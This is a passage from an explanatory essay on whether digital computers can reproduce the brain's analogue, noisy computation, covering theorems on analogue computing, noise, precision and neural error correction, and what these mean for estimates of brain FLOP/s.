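*A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Milinkovic, 2026) summarises a theory that Milinkovic and Aru published in 2025. They accept that the brain computes, but not in the way a program runs on a machine. They describe biological computation as hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes and continuous changes in voltage and chemistry constantly affect each other. They also call it "scale-inseparable", because processes from ion channels up to whole-brain activity depend on one another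 so closely that no level contains an algorithm that the levels below merely carry out. They summarise this as "the algorithm is the substrate", and think the brain's limited energy supply explains it, since keeping the levels separate would take too much energy.

If they are right, the brain has no equivalent of the 6502's instruction level, and an estimate based on a model of neurons and synapses may be too low.

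As evidence, Milinkovic's talk describes how he and his colleagues measured how strongly the brain's large-scale activity depends on its small-scale activity. The dependence was greater during wakefulness than in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, although ketamine, another anaesthetic, sometimes left it unchanged or increased it. These results suggest that the two scales are connected, and more closely in some states than in others, but they don't show that every simplified model must fail. Weather forecasters, for example, don't model individual molecules, even though large and small movements of air also affect each other.

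SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) argues that software is itself a configuration of hardware. Loading a program changes the physical state of a computer's memory, so the algorithm is the substrate in a computer too. This is a good answer to the slogan about algorithm and substrate, but it is still difficult in practice to find out which details of an untidy system can be left out.

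Milinkovic and Aru's theory is mainly about consciousness. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), they have not fully established that these features are essential to consciousness rather than incidental to how biology produces it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that their theory allows materials other than living tissue to support consciousness if they have the right kind of organisation. Milinkovic also accepts that digital systems can become more capable. A sufficient budget concerns only what a system can do, so no such budget would be wrong just because the theory was right about consciousness.

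Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has also described computation that cannot be separated from its hardware, in his case as a way to build computers. An ordinary computer program can run on any number of machines and outlast them all, so Hinton calls this kind of computation immortal. It requires chips that behave identically, and making them takes money and energy. In 2022 he proposed giving up this requirement. Each device would be cheap, efficient and slightly different from the rest, and would learn settings that suited its own peculiarities. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the settings would be of little use in another device and the knowledge in them would be lost when the hardware failed. Brains seem to work this way, since one person's synaptic weights would make no sense in another person's brain.

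*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) goes further and argues, with the help of an additional assumption, that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one, which nobody could program. For the brain's tasks, though, the best reply is Hinton's own point that a second device can learn to imitate the first by training on its outputs, a method known as distillation. The first device's settings don't carry over, but much of its skill does, as when a teacher trains a student. Mortal computation therefore makes a system hard to copy part by part without preventing a digital machine from learning to do the same things.

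### What follows for measurement

Brette denies that the brain is a computer, but he gives an example of how a digital computer can model part of a brain. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations describing how the voltage across a neuron's membrane changes as ions flow through it. Brette points out that these equations are a model and not an algorithm, just as the laws of planetary motion are not a program that the planets run. He adds that an algorithm can simulate the equations. The algorithm advances the voltage in small time steps, though the voltage across a real membrane does not change in such steps.

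Whether a system is a digital computer and whether a digital computer can model it are therefore separate questions. A good simulation of a neuron would not prove that the neuron is a computer. Someone who is sure that a neuron isn't a computer can still multiply the FLOP in each time step by the number of steps per second to get a meaningful FLOP/s figure. That figure describes the simulation, so it depends on which equations the researcher chose, how short the steps are and how much error is acceptable.

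## Can a digital computer reproduce an analogue system, and at what cost?

A digital computer can store only a finite number of values, so some critics conclude that a digital copy of a brain must miss something. Mathematicians have studied versions of this question since the 1940s and have settled much of it with theorems.

### How much a noisy signal can carry

An analogue signal seems to hold unlimited detail because it can change at every instant and its value at each instant could have endless decimal places.

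By the sampling theorem, if a signal contains no frequencies above B hertz (Hz, or cycles per second), then 2B evenly spaced measurements a second determine the whole curve. This includes the parts between measurements, because an extra wiggle there would require a frequency above B. A signal limited to 100 Hz therefore needs 200 measurements a second.

Noise deals with the second. If random disturbances shift a voltage by about a millivolt, its sixth decimal place reveals nothing about the message. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the exact limit in 1948:

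C = B log2(1 + S/N)

Here S is the average power of the signal, N is the power of the noise, and C is the channel's capacity, the highest rate in bits per second at which it can carry data with as few errors as desired. The formula assumes that the signal's power is limited and the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve). With a bandwidth of 100 Hz and a signal 100 times as powerful as the noise, log2(101) is about 6.66, so the capacity is about 666 bits per second, or 3.3 bits per measurement. Making the signal 10,000 times as powerful as the noise would only about double the capacity, to 1,329 bits per second. Capacity becomes infinite only if the noise is zero.

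Real signals have no perfectly sharp frequency limit, so an engineer has to choose a cutoff that loses little of the signal. The 100 Hz figure is just an example, and a spike lasting a millisecond would need a bandwidth of roughly 1,000 Hz.

Neither result establishes how many FLOP/s a brain needs, because a signal's information rate does not determine how much computation is needed to process it. For instance, a chess position fits into 250 bits, which the 100 Hz channel could carry in under half a second. Choosing a move from that position might take one lookup in a table of openings or billions of operations.

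### A network that outdoes every digital computer

Some analogue machines can, in theory, do things that no digital computer can. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) describes one made of a fixed number of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. At each step, every unit multiplies the signals it receives by fixed weights and adds the results. It passes on this total, or 0 if the total is below 0 and 1 if it is above 1. The network's input and final answer are strings of 0s and 1s, so only its internal workings are analogue.

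*Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) explains that what the neural network can compute depends on its weights. If the weights are whole numbers, the network is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. If they are fractions, it can compute anything a Turing machine can, which is an idealised digital computer with unlimited memory. If they are exact real numbers, whose digits may continue forever without a pattern, it can compute more than a Turing machine can.

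A single weight can supply all the extra power. For each input length, some circuit of logic gates gives the right answer to every input of that length. Siegelmann and Sontag encode all these circuits, in order, as an infinite string of digits and make that string the value of one weight. For a seven-digit input, the network reads through the weight until it reaches the seventh circuit, then runs it. The string uses only even digits in base 9, which leaves gaps between the possible values, so the network never has to distinguish two almost equal numbers. About 1,000 units are enough, and all the other weights can be fractions.

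This list of circuits can be one that no program could generate. The digits could contain the answers to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem in every case. With enough time, a suitable network could answer any yes-or-no question about strings of digits. Even if its running time is limited to polynomial growth (no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), it can still solve some problems that no Turing machine can.

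The weight in effect stores an infinitely long list of answers, which something would have had to put there. Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997), in *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, later showed that the power of such networks depends on how much information their weights contain.

Siegelmann and Sontag compare their network's weights to physical constants such as the stiffness of a spring, which affect a system's behaviour whether or not anyone can measure them. But they also prove that the network doesn't need exact weights for any calculation of limited length. Over T steps, it gives the same answers if every number in it is cut off after a number of bits proportional to T. This is because an error grows by at most a fixed factor at each step, so each extra step requires only a fixed number of extra bits. If the factor is 2, a thousand steps need roughly a thousand bits. To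 have an advantage over digital machines, the network would therefore have to use differences of less than one part in 10^301, whereas the best atomic clocks are accurate to about 18 digits.

Siegelmann and Sontag concede that their result may be irrelevant to human thought, since researchers often regard neurons as low-precision devices. But they suggest that imprecision may limit only what outside observers can measure, while the network itself works with exact values.

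### What noise takes away

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, close off this escape by putting the noise inside the machine, where it disturbs the values used in the next step. They assume that:

- the machine works in separate time steps, and its state stays within a bounded range;
- noise shifts the state at every step, and the probability density of the new state has no sudden jumps, except at the boundaries between a finite number of regions;
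- the final answer must be right with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin.

The noise can be as weak as one likes and can depend on the current state, and the noise in one unit can be related to the noise in another. Under these assumptions, the machine can do no more than a finite automaton, even with exact real weights and unlimited time. The theorem also covers networks of noisy spiking neurons.

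Roughly, this happens because two states that differ by much less than the noise lead to almost the same probabilities for everything that follows, so the machine can't reliably use the difference. A bounded range has room for only a finite number of states that differ enough to matter.

A finite automaton can still be a powerful computer. A laptop is one, because its memory is limited, and 16 gigabytes of memory can be in about 2^128,000,000,000 different states. Maass and Orponen also prove that for any task a finite automaton can do, there is an analogue network that does it without error, as long as the noise can't shift any value by more than some small amount.

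Gaussian noise is worse, because it occasionally produces a very large shift. Maass and Sontag show in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a network with feedback and this kind of noise cannot even store indefinitely whether its input began with a 0. For long inputs, its output can depend only on a limited number of the most recent symbols. In their proof, at each step the noise has at least a fixed probability, c, of replacing the current state with an unrelated one. The chance that stored information survives r steps is therefore at most (1 − c)^r. If c is 1 per cent, that chance is below 0.005 per cent after a thousand steps.

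The theorem could still apply to brains, even though people remember their childhoods, because it doesn't fix the size of c. If c were 10^-12 and each step lasted a millisecond, a memory would typically last about 30 years. A laptop's voltages are subject to similar noise, so in principle the theorem applies to laptops too, but in practice error correction can make c extremely small. Maass and Sontag show how to protect a network that has no feedback by multiplying its weights by a large factor. This pushes each unit so close to one of its two extreme outputs that noise rarely matters and the units behave almost digitally.

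Both theorems assume separate time steps, whereas a brain changes continuously. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) describes a broader postulate about physical systems. If a system with a given amount of memory can solve a problem, even with unlimited time, then a digital computer can solve it with an amount of memory polynomial in the system's. Researchers have proved this for several kinds of system and noise, but not for all. A critic who still thinks that analogue signals make the brain impossible to reproduce with a digital program would need to find a kind of noise that these results don't cover, or some way for the brain to avoid noise altogether.

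### How much slower is the digital version?

A digital simulation that is possible in principle could still be too slow to be practical. In *The Complexity of Analog Computation* (1986), Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson asked whether analogue machines might solve some problems far faster than digital ones. They proposed a "Strong Church's Thesis", that a digital computer can simulate any analogue computer in time at most polynomial in the resources the analogue computer uses. These resources include size, mass and energy as well as time, because a machine could otherwise appear fast by using an enormous voltage.

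Analogue machines need far more physical resources as precision increases. Suppose a machine represents whole numbers by voltages and can distinguish levels one millivolt apart. It needs a range of about 1 volt for ten-bit numbers, 1,000 volts for twenty-bit numbers and a million volts for thirty-bit numbers. A digital machine needs only ten more wires for each additional ten bits. Vergis and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which rules out efficient analogue machines for problems that involve very large numbers.

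Other problems suit analogue machines. To find out whether roads connect two towns, one can build the road network out of wire, connect a battery to the two points and see whether a current flows. A harder example in the paper is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a long list of conditions. Computer scientists know of no digital method that solves every case in polynomial time, and most think none exists. Vergis and colleagues designed a machine of shafts, gears and cams in which one shaft turns if and only if the conditions have a solution. With infinitely accurate parts, it could give the answer as quickly as anyone liked. If the strong thesis is true and 3-SAT is as hard as most experts think, a real version must need an amount of time or some other resource that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

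They then prove the thesis for machines that obey well-behaved differential equations, which covers part of classical physics. The digital computer follows the solution in small steps, and the number of steps grows at most polynomially with how sharply the solution bends and how accurate the answer must be. The proof excludes quantum and random systems, for which the question was still open when they wrote.

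*Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (Bournez, Graça and Pouly, 2016) addresses the further problem of how to measure an analogue machine's running time. Clock time doesn't work, because in theory one can always speed the machine up. If it takes one second for the first stage of a calculation, half a second for the next, a quarter for the one after that, and so on, it completes infinitely many stages in two seconds.

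They solve this by measuring the length of the path that the machine's variables trace. For example, two variables that follow a sine and a cosine trace a circle. Running the machine twice as fast completes the circle in half the time, but the length of the circle stays the same. With this measure, they prove that analogue machines governed by polynomial differential equations can solve in polynomial length exactly the problems that digital computers can solve in polynomial time. The result covers the general-purpose analogue computer that Shannon described in 1941. It doesn't cover every differential equation, and some of those it leaves out still allow the trick of infinitely many stages.

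Neither kind of machine has an exponential advantage over the other, at least for the systems these theorems cover. But a simulation counts as polynomial whether it takes three digital operations for every analogue one or a trillion. Even the transistor-level emulators of the 6502 chip count as efficient by this standard, though they use up to a million host cycles for each original cycle. Estimates of 10^15 and 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain also differ by a factor of a million, so we can't use theorems about polynomial time to choose between them.

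### One neuron in small steps

A simple neuron model shows where the constant comes from. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, input pushes up the neuron's voltage V while charge leaks out through its membrane:

τ dV/dt = E − V

V is the voltage above its resting level, E is the level V would reach if the input stayed constant, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly V approaches E. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and V returns to zero. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, E is 20 millivolts and the threshold is 15 millivolts. The exact solution gives a first spike after 27.73 milliseconds.

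A digital program can advance the voltage in steps of length h:

new V = V + (h/τ)(E − V)

The computer calculates h/τ once, in advance. Each step then takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition. Counting the comparison with the threshold as one more operation gives 4 FLOP per step.

| Time step | First spike | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 28 ms | 4,000 | 3.4 × 10^14 |
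| 0.1 ms | 27.7 ms | 40,000 | 3.4 × 10^15 |
| 0.01 ms | 27.72 ms | 400,000 | 3.4 × 10^16 |

The last column excludes the computation needed for synapses, and more detailed neuron models can require hundreds of times as much computation per millisecond. Even so, the choice of time step alone changes the total by a factor of 100.

Whether the shorter steps are worth the extra computation depends on how precisely the spikes need to be timed. With steps of 1 millisecond, the simulated neuron fires 35.7 times a second instead of 36.1, an error of 1 per cent. But the delays add up, and after a second its spikes are about 10 milliseconds late. Carlsmith guesses that the rate of firing is enough in many parts of the brain, though not in all. Barn owls, for instance, use extremely precise spike timing to tell where a sound comes from.

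A more accurate method can also need less computation. While the input stays constant, the program can skip the steps and calculate directly when the next spike will occur, as τ ln(E/(E − 15)). If a logarithm takes 20 FLOP, this method uses fewer than 1,000 FLOP/s and gives the exact answer. The advantage disappears if thousands of separate inputs arrive every second, because the program must then recalculate after each one. The amount of computation therefore depends on the method and the input as well as on the neuron.

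The same model shows how pessimistic a general guarantee can be. Ignoring rounding, Vergis and colleagues prove that the error after a time T is at most

(hR/2) × (e^(λT) − 1)/λ

where R measures how sharply the solution bends and λ limits how fast two nearby solutions can move apart. For this neuron, with its spikes switched off, R is 0.05 millivolts per millisecond squared and λ is 0.05 per millisecond. With 1-millisecond steps, the formula guarantees only that the error after one second is below about 3 × 10^21 millivolts. The real error never exceeds 0.19. The formula has to allow for systems in which errors grow exponentially, whereas in this neuron the leak makes them shrink.

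### Chaos

Networks of neurons can amplify errors that would fade in a single neuron. Carlsmith describes a simulation by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman in which altering one spike out of millions completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second.

In such a network, more accurate arithmetic only postpones the divergence. If errors grew tenfold every 30 milliseconds, a program that calculated to 16 digits would stay close to the original for about half a second, and each further digit would add 30 milliseconds. So critics who appeal to chaos are right that no digital copy could match every spike of a particular brain for long.

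But two runs of the same brain would also soon differ in detail, even if somebody could start both from exactly the same state. Synapses are partly random, so they constantly add and remove spikes. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated from experiments on rats that one extra spike in a neuron of the cortex causes about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. People can read and walk despite this noise, which suggests that these abilities don't depend on the exact pattern of spikes.

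A fairer target is typical behaviour. A simulated pinball table can't predict where a particular ball will go, but it can produce the right spread of scores. For a neuron, one can ask whether the model's response differs from the cell's by more than the cell's responses to the same input differ from each other. Carlsmith cites a 2016 talk by the neuroscientist Markus Meister about a fairly simple model of cells in the retina. The model's output had a correlation of about 80 per cent with a cell's response to a film, while the cell's responses to repeated showings had a correlation of 85 to 90 per cent with each other.

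A weakness of this test is that some of the variation between showings may be a response to something the experimenters didn't control, such as a change in the neuron's internal state. A model that treats this variation as noise would leave out something useful. Matching the statistics may not be enough, either. Carlsmith points out that somebody could predict the volume and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

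Noise can even make typical behaviour easier to calculate. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* reports that some noiseless systems can simulate a Turing machine, which can make their long-run behaviour impossible to compute. With a small amount of noise, the share of time such a system spends in each possible state becomes computable. A digital copy of a person's brain that was accurate in this statistical sense could do what the original can do, but it could not predict exactly what the person would say tomorrow.

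### How many bits does each number need?

A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Christof Koch thinks that noise limits a neuron's voltage to a resolution of 6 or 7 bits, or about a hundred distinguishable levels. Most estimates of the precision of a synapse's strength are lower. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough to model the effect of a spike. Precision greatly affects the amount of computation needed, since multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers by the school method takes 1,024 one-bit products, compared with 64 for two 8-bit numbers.

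But a calculation sometimes needs more levels than noise leaves distinguishable. Suppose the program for the neuron above stores V in 8 bits, which gives levels about 0.08 millivolts apart over the range from 0 to 20 millivolts. The program still works with a time step of 1 millisecond. With 0.1 milliseconds, V gets stuck at about 12 millivolts, because each change is less than half the gap between levels and the program rounds it to zero. With 0.01 milliseconds, V never leaves zero. In both cases the neuron never spikes, even though a shorter time step should make the simulation more accurate. The program can avoid this by keeping extra bits for V, or by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.

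Tests on larger systems also suggest that coarse weights are often good enough. In 2012 Thomas Pfeil and colleagues simulated a spiking network that had to detect synchronised inputs, and found that 4 bits for each synaptic weight were sufficient. They tested only one small task, so the result doesn't show that 4 bits would be enough for a whole brain.

Modern AI models provide evidence from much harder tasks. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models that store most of their weights in just over 4 bits each. Earlier that year, Microsoft researchers released a small language model in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and it performed about as well as ordinary models of similar size. Nvidia researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, and its accuracy was close to that of a version trained in 8-bit arithmetic. All three systems use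 higher precision for some parts. Microsoft's model uses 8 bits for the signals that pass between its layers, and Nvidia's team kept some layers at higher precision because training became unstable without them.

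## How do noisy analogue systems correct errors, and does this change the count?

If a brain's signals are accurate to only a few bits, each step of a calculation adds error, so a long calculation should end in noise. Either the brain takes few steps in sequence, as von Neumann thought, or something corrects the errors. Error correction matters to estimates of computing power because it uses neurons and spikes whose work a reliable digital machine would not need to reproduce.

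### Restoring a signal

Suppose a signal passes through a chain of analogue stages, and each stage adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the signal's full range. The errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total error grows with the square root of the number of stages. After 100 stages, it is about 10 per cent of the range.

Now suppose the signal has only two allowed levels, 0 and 1, and a circuit after each stage outputs whichever level is nearer. If each stage adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of full scale, the noise must shift the signal by five standard deviations to cross the halfway point. With Gaussian noise, this happens about 3 times in 10 million per stage, or 3 times in 100,000 over the whole chain. Without restoration, the same noise would have built up to 100 per cent of full scale.

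A system can restore a signal only if it gives up the values between the allowed levels. With four levels instead of two, the nearest threshold is a sixth of full scale away instead of a half, so the noise must stay below about 3.3 per cent of full scale to keep the same five-standard-deviation margin. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's patent *Analog computation device using separated analog signals* describes a circuit that restores signals to any number of levels. Several analogue stages compute with continuous values, and the circuit then moves the result to the nearest level. If noise has already pushed the signal past a threshold, the circuit restores it to the wrong level.

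Networks of simple neurons can have a similar margin. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) proves that a network of threshold units with whole-number weights makes no errors if every disturbance to a unit's total input stays below one half. Replicating every unit multiplies this margin.

### Voting and averaging

In 1956 von Neumann considered a harder case, in which the parts that correct errors are as unreliable as the rest. He proposed replacing each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same bit, and correcting errors by majority vote.

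If three copies of a logic gate each fail 1 per cent of the time, independently, at least two of them fail together only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But the gate that takes the majority vote also fails 1 per cent of the time, so its output is wrong slightly more often than a single gate's. Voting helps over many steps. Without it, a signal that passes through 100 such gates is wrong 43 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent of a coin toss. If a bundle of wires carries copies of the signal, with voting after every step, and the bundle is large enough to keep the errors nearly independent, each wire is wrong only about 1 per cent of the time however long the chain is. The majority of a large bundle is therefore almost certain to be right.

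*Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to make the probability of error as small as desired. The method replaces each gate with nine copies and sends their outputs, in groups of three, to voting circuits made from the same kind of gate. It then replaces each of those gates in the same way, and so on. Every round multiplies the number of gates by a fixed factor but roughly squares the probability of error, provided each gate fails less than about 2.36 per cent of the time. Above that threshold, the extra gates add more errors than they remove. A better arrangement of the same gates tolerates failure rates up to about 8.9 per cent.

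No arrangement of components can compute reliably if the components are too noisy. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), three-way voting stops helping once each component fails one time in six. The paper also gives a result from William Evans and Leonard Schulman, that reliable computation is impossible when components with k inputs fail at a rate above (1 − 1/√k)/2. This limit is 14.6 per cent for two inputs but 49.4 per cent for 7,000, roughly the number of synapses on a neuron in the neocortex. In principle, then, a component with many inputs can tolerate much more noise than an ordinary logic gate.

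Voting works well for bits because each copy is either right or wrong. If each of 25 copies is wrong 10 per cent of the time and a reliable circuit counts the votes, the majority is wrong less than twice in ten million votes. Continuous values are harder to protect because every copy is slightly wrong. Averaging N copies reduces noise of size σ to σ/√N, so 25 copies reduce it only by a factor of five. Making a value ten times as accurate takes 100 copies, and a thousand times as accurate takes a million.

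### A code for position

Some neurons seem to use a much more efficient method. Each grid cell in the entorhinal cortex fires when an animal is at any of many places that form a regular pattern across the floor. Grid cells belong to several networks, each with a different spacing between these places. The activity of one network shows how far the animal has moved through the current repeat of the pattern (its phase), but not which repeat it is in.

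As a simple example of the method, suppose a rat is 93 cm from the start of a straight 140 cm track, and the networks have spacings of 40, 50 and 70 cm.

1. Each network records the remainder after dividing the position by its spacing. The remainders are 13, 43 and 23 cm.
2. Noise changes them to 16, 41 and 24 cm.
3. Each network is now consistent with several positions. For the 40 cm spacing these are 16, 56, 96 and 136 cm; for the 50 cm spacing, 41 and 91; for the 70 cm spacing, 24 and 94.
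4. The three networks nearly agree at 96, 91 and 94 cm, and nowhere else. The decoder chooses about 94 cm.
5. The decoder resets the phase in each network to the value for 94 cm, so that the networks agree again.

To measure agreement, the decoder gives each possible position x a score, which is the sum over all the networks of

cos(2π(x/λ − φ))

where λ is the spacing and φ is the noisy phase as a fraction of a cycle. A perfect match scores 3. Here 94 cm scores 2.88, and the best rival, at the far end of the track, scores 1.25.

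The code is accurate because noise shifts the phase by a fraction of a cycle, so a shorter cycle gives a smaller error in position. An error of 7.5 per cent of a cycle is 3 cm for the 40 cm spacing, but it would be 10.5 cm for a network with a single cycle covering the whole 1.4-metre track. The code can also detect errors because it leaves most combinations of phases unused. These three spacings could distinguish positions along 14 metres before the combinations repeated, and the track is only a tenth of that length. In rare cases, the noise is strong enough that the phases agree best at a completely wrong position, which causes a large error.

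Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) tested the code on a photograph by treating the brightness of each pixel as a position. They added noise and decoded the result, then repeated this 20 times. With 18 spacings and 50 neurons for each, the picture stayed close to the original. With the same number of neurons, an ordinary population code, in which each neuron responds to a single range of values, left the picture badly degraded.

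That comparison leaves out the neurons that decode the grid code, and in Sreenivasan and Fiete's model their number grows in proportion to the range of positions. When they included those neurons, for a rat covering 300 metres, with 12 spacings and 1,000 to 10,000 neurons per spacing, the error was still only about a fortieth to a fiftieth of an ordinary code's. But the advantage no longer grew exponentially with the number of spacings. They argue that decoding neurons also do other useful work, such as combining the grid signal with expectations about where the animal could be, and that an ordinary code would benefit from them too. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012) likewise showed that the resolution of nested codes resembling grid cells can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each neuron is noisy.

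In the model, each decoding cell represents one place, and the places are 10 cm apart. The phases are analogue quantities, but resetting them moves the position to one of a finite set of values. If the brain does this, it gives an analogue signal the main advantage of a digital one.

### Attractors and spikes

A network can also correct errors without a separate decoder. In an attractor network, the connections between neurons make certain patterns of activity stable, so activity that differs slightly from one of these patterns moves back towards it.

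The Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, stores separate patterns and, when given a damaged version of one, usually settles into the original. This protection uses a lot of neurons. Chaudhuri and Fiete note in *Bipartite expander Hopfield networks as self-decoding high-capacity error correcting codes* that a standard network of N neurons can store only about N arbitrary patterns, whereas an efficient code of the same length can represent a number that grows exponentially with N. Fiete, Schwab and Tran (2014) explain in *A binary Hopfield network with 1/log(n) information rate* that the information stored per neuron therefore tends to zero as the standard network gets larger.

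A continuous attractor network has an unbroken range of stable patterns, which suits it to representing a quantity such as phase. The network removes noise that pushes activity away from the stable patterns, but not noise that shifts activity to a neighbouring stable pattern, because that pattern is equally stable. These small shifts add up. Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, simulated networks that tracked position from an animal's speed and direction. With realistic noise, the networks stayed accurate for at most about 10 to 100 metres and 1 to 10 minutes.

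Recordings support parts of this picture. In two dimensions, phases repeat in both directions, so they should form the surface of a doughnut, or torus. World Wide's *Firing Positions*, a talk abstract, describes recordings of hundreds of grid cells in which each network's activity did form a torus, both when the animals were awake and when they slept. According to Neuroscience News' *Grid Cells Help Mice Mentally Map Their Location in the Dark*, Lisa Giocomo and colleagues found in 2015 that grid cells accumulate errors with time and distance, and that contact with the edge of the enclosure corrects them. Some correction in the brain therefore comes from new information about the outside world, which could reduce the need for very reliable internal calculation.

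Axons also restore signals by regenerating spikes, and the way a neuron produces spikes can limit errors too. In *Neuronal Spike Generation Mechanism as an Oversampling, Noise-shaping A-to-D Converter*, Chklovskii and Soudry note that dendrites smooth out changes faster than about 30 Hz, yet the mechanism that produces spikes can follow changes up to about 300 Hz. They suggest that neurons need the extra speed to represent a graded current with all-or-nothing pulses.

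If a neuron fired at random, at an average rate proportional to the current, a period with ten expected spikes would typically have about three too many or too few, an error of roughly 32 per cent. A neuron that adds up its input and subtracts a fixed amount after each spike carries the remainder forward, so its count is off by at most about one, or 10 per cent. In recordings from ferrets, mice and fruit flies, Chklovskii and Soudry found that real neurons encoded slow changes in current more accurately than either a random neuron or a simple integrate-and-fire model. A fixed filter applied to the spikes recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the current. They also suggest that the firing threshold removes noise, because small fluctuations produce no spike, but they did not test this.

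### Can unreliable neurons compute reliably?

A brain may protect a stored position well and still make errors whenever it calculates. Zlokapa and colleagues therefore distinguish error correction, which assumes the correcting parts are perfect, from fault tolerance, which allows for any part to fail.

They model a neuron with two faults. Each synapse fails with probability p and transmits nothing when it does, and each neuron's output includes Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Voting can deal with failed synapses, but averaging is too weak against the Gaussian noise, so they use a version of the grid code for that. They prove that if p and σ are below certain thresholds p0 and σ0, both greater than zero, unreliable neurons can carry out any calculation made of N logic gates with a total probability of error no greater than ε. The number of neurons needed is at most proportional to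 N multiplied by a fixed power of log(N/ε), so it grows slowly as ε falls. If the power is 1, making a million-gate calculation a thousand times as reliable, with ε falling from 10^-3 to 10^-6, takes only a third more neurons.

In this construction, the neurons calculate and correct errors in the same operation. When they compute "and", for example, position 0 stands for false and some position a stands for true. Adding the phases of the two inputs gives the phases of 0, a or 2a. A decoder selects the best fit of the three, which removes most of the noise. An encoder then produces fresh phases for "true" if the decoder selected 2a, and for "false" otherwise.

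The number of spacings needed grows only logarithmically with 1/ε but exponentially with the noise variance σ². Grid cells have only about ten spacings, which are too few by themselves to cope with realistic noise. However, each spacing has thousands of neurons, and averaging over R of them reduces σ² to σ²/R.

In an earlier version of *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, Zlokapa and colleagues simulated a gate with 10 spacings and 3,000 repetitions of each. The gate tolerated synaptic failure of about 0.7 and noise of about 1.4, which is larger than the neurons' entire output range of 0 to 1. They put the biological values near 0.5 for both, well inside the fault-tolerant region.

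This shows that neurons as noisy as real ones could compute with any desired reliability, but not that the cortex contains such a circuit. Zlokapa and colleagues say that fault-tolerant computation in the brain "remains uncertain without experimental verification". Known grid cells represent position and similar quantities, not general logic. The design also needs 30,000 neurons to hold the phases of a single signal. The calculation assumes that errors in different neurons are independent. Averaging would not remove a disturbance that affected thousands of neurons in the same way.

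The brain may not need this level of reliability. *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm for Scientific Computing* (2026) argues that algorithms modelled on the brain should tolerate modest noise without added error correction.

Experiments with language models provide some support for this. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, trained thousands of models while simulated faults randomly removed blocks of four products from their main calculations. The faults changed every time a model ran, so it could not learn to avoid particular broken parts. The researchers then worked out how large a fault-free model would need to be to perform equally well. The ratio of that size to the faulty model's size is the share of the faulty model that does useful work instead of compensating for errors.

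If copying were the models' only protection against faults, this share should have kept shrinking as the models grew. It fell at first but rose beyond a certain size, which suggests that training had produced something more like the grid code. The largest models had about a billion weights, so McCourt and colleagues only conjecture that the trend continues. Fault tolerance also required more training data, and some supporting operations remained free of faults. Models trained without faults did badly when the same faults appeared later, so neural networks don't automatically tolerate noise. But training can produce this tolerance without anyone designing an error-correcting code.

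### What precision costs

Repetition also helps to explain why a brain might use analogue signals. *Efficient precise computation with noisy components* (Sarpeshkar, 1997), a doctoral thesis, and *Analog Versus Digital* (Sarpeshkar, 1998) compared the resources that analogue and digital machines need to reach the same precision.

An analogue machine can use physics directly to perform some operations. For example, when two wires meet, their currents add. In his patent, Sarpeshkar estimates that a digital circuit needs 224 transistors to add two 8-bit numbers. So at low precision, the analogue method needs far less hardware.

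Each extra bit of precision in an analogue system takes four times the resources, because it requires halving the noise, and noise falls only with the square root of the number of copies averaged. Going from 8 to 16 bits therefore multiplies the resources needed by 4^8, or about 65,000, while a digital system needs only twice as many.

A hybrid machine spreads a number over several analogue wires, each with only a few bits of precision, and restores the signals between stages. The wires work like the dials of an old mileage counter. When the charge on one wire reaches its limit, the circuit resets it and sends a spike to the next wire, which counts the resets.

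The figures in this example are invented. A 4-bit analogue adder uses 1 unit of resources, and each extra bit quadruples that. A digital adder uses 25 units per bit. The hybrid uses 1 unit for each 4-bit analogue adder and another 10 to restore its signal and connect it to the next.

| Precision | One analogue wire | Digital | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1 | 100 | 11 |
| 8 bits | 256 | 200 | 22 |
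| 12 bits | 65,536 | 300 | 33 |

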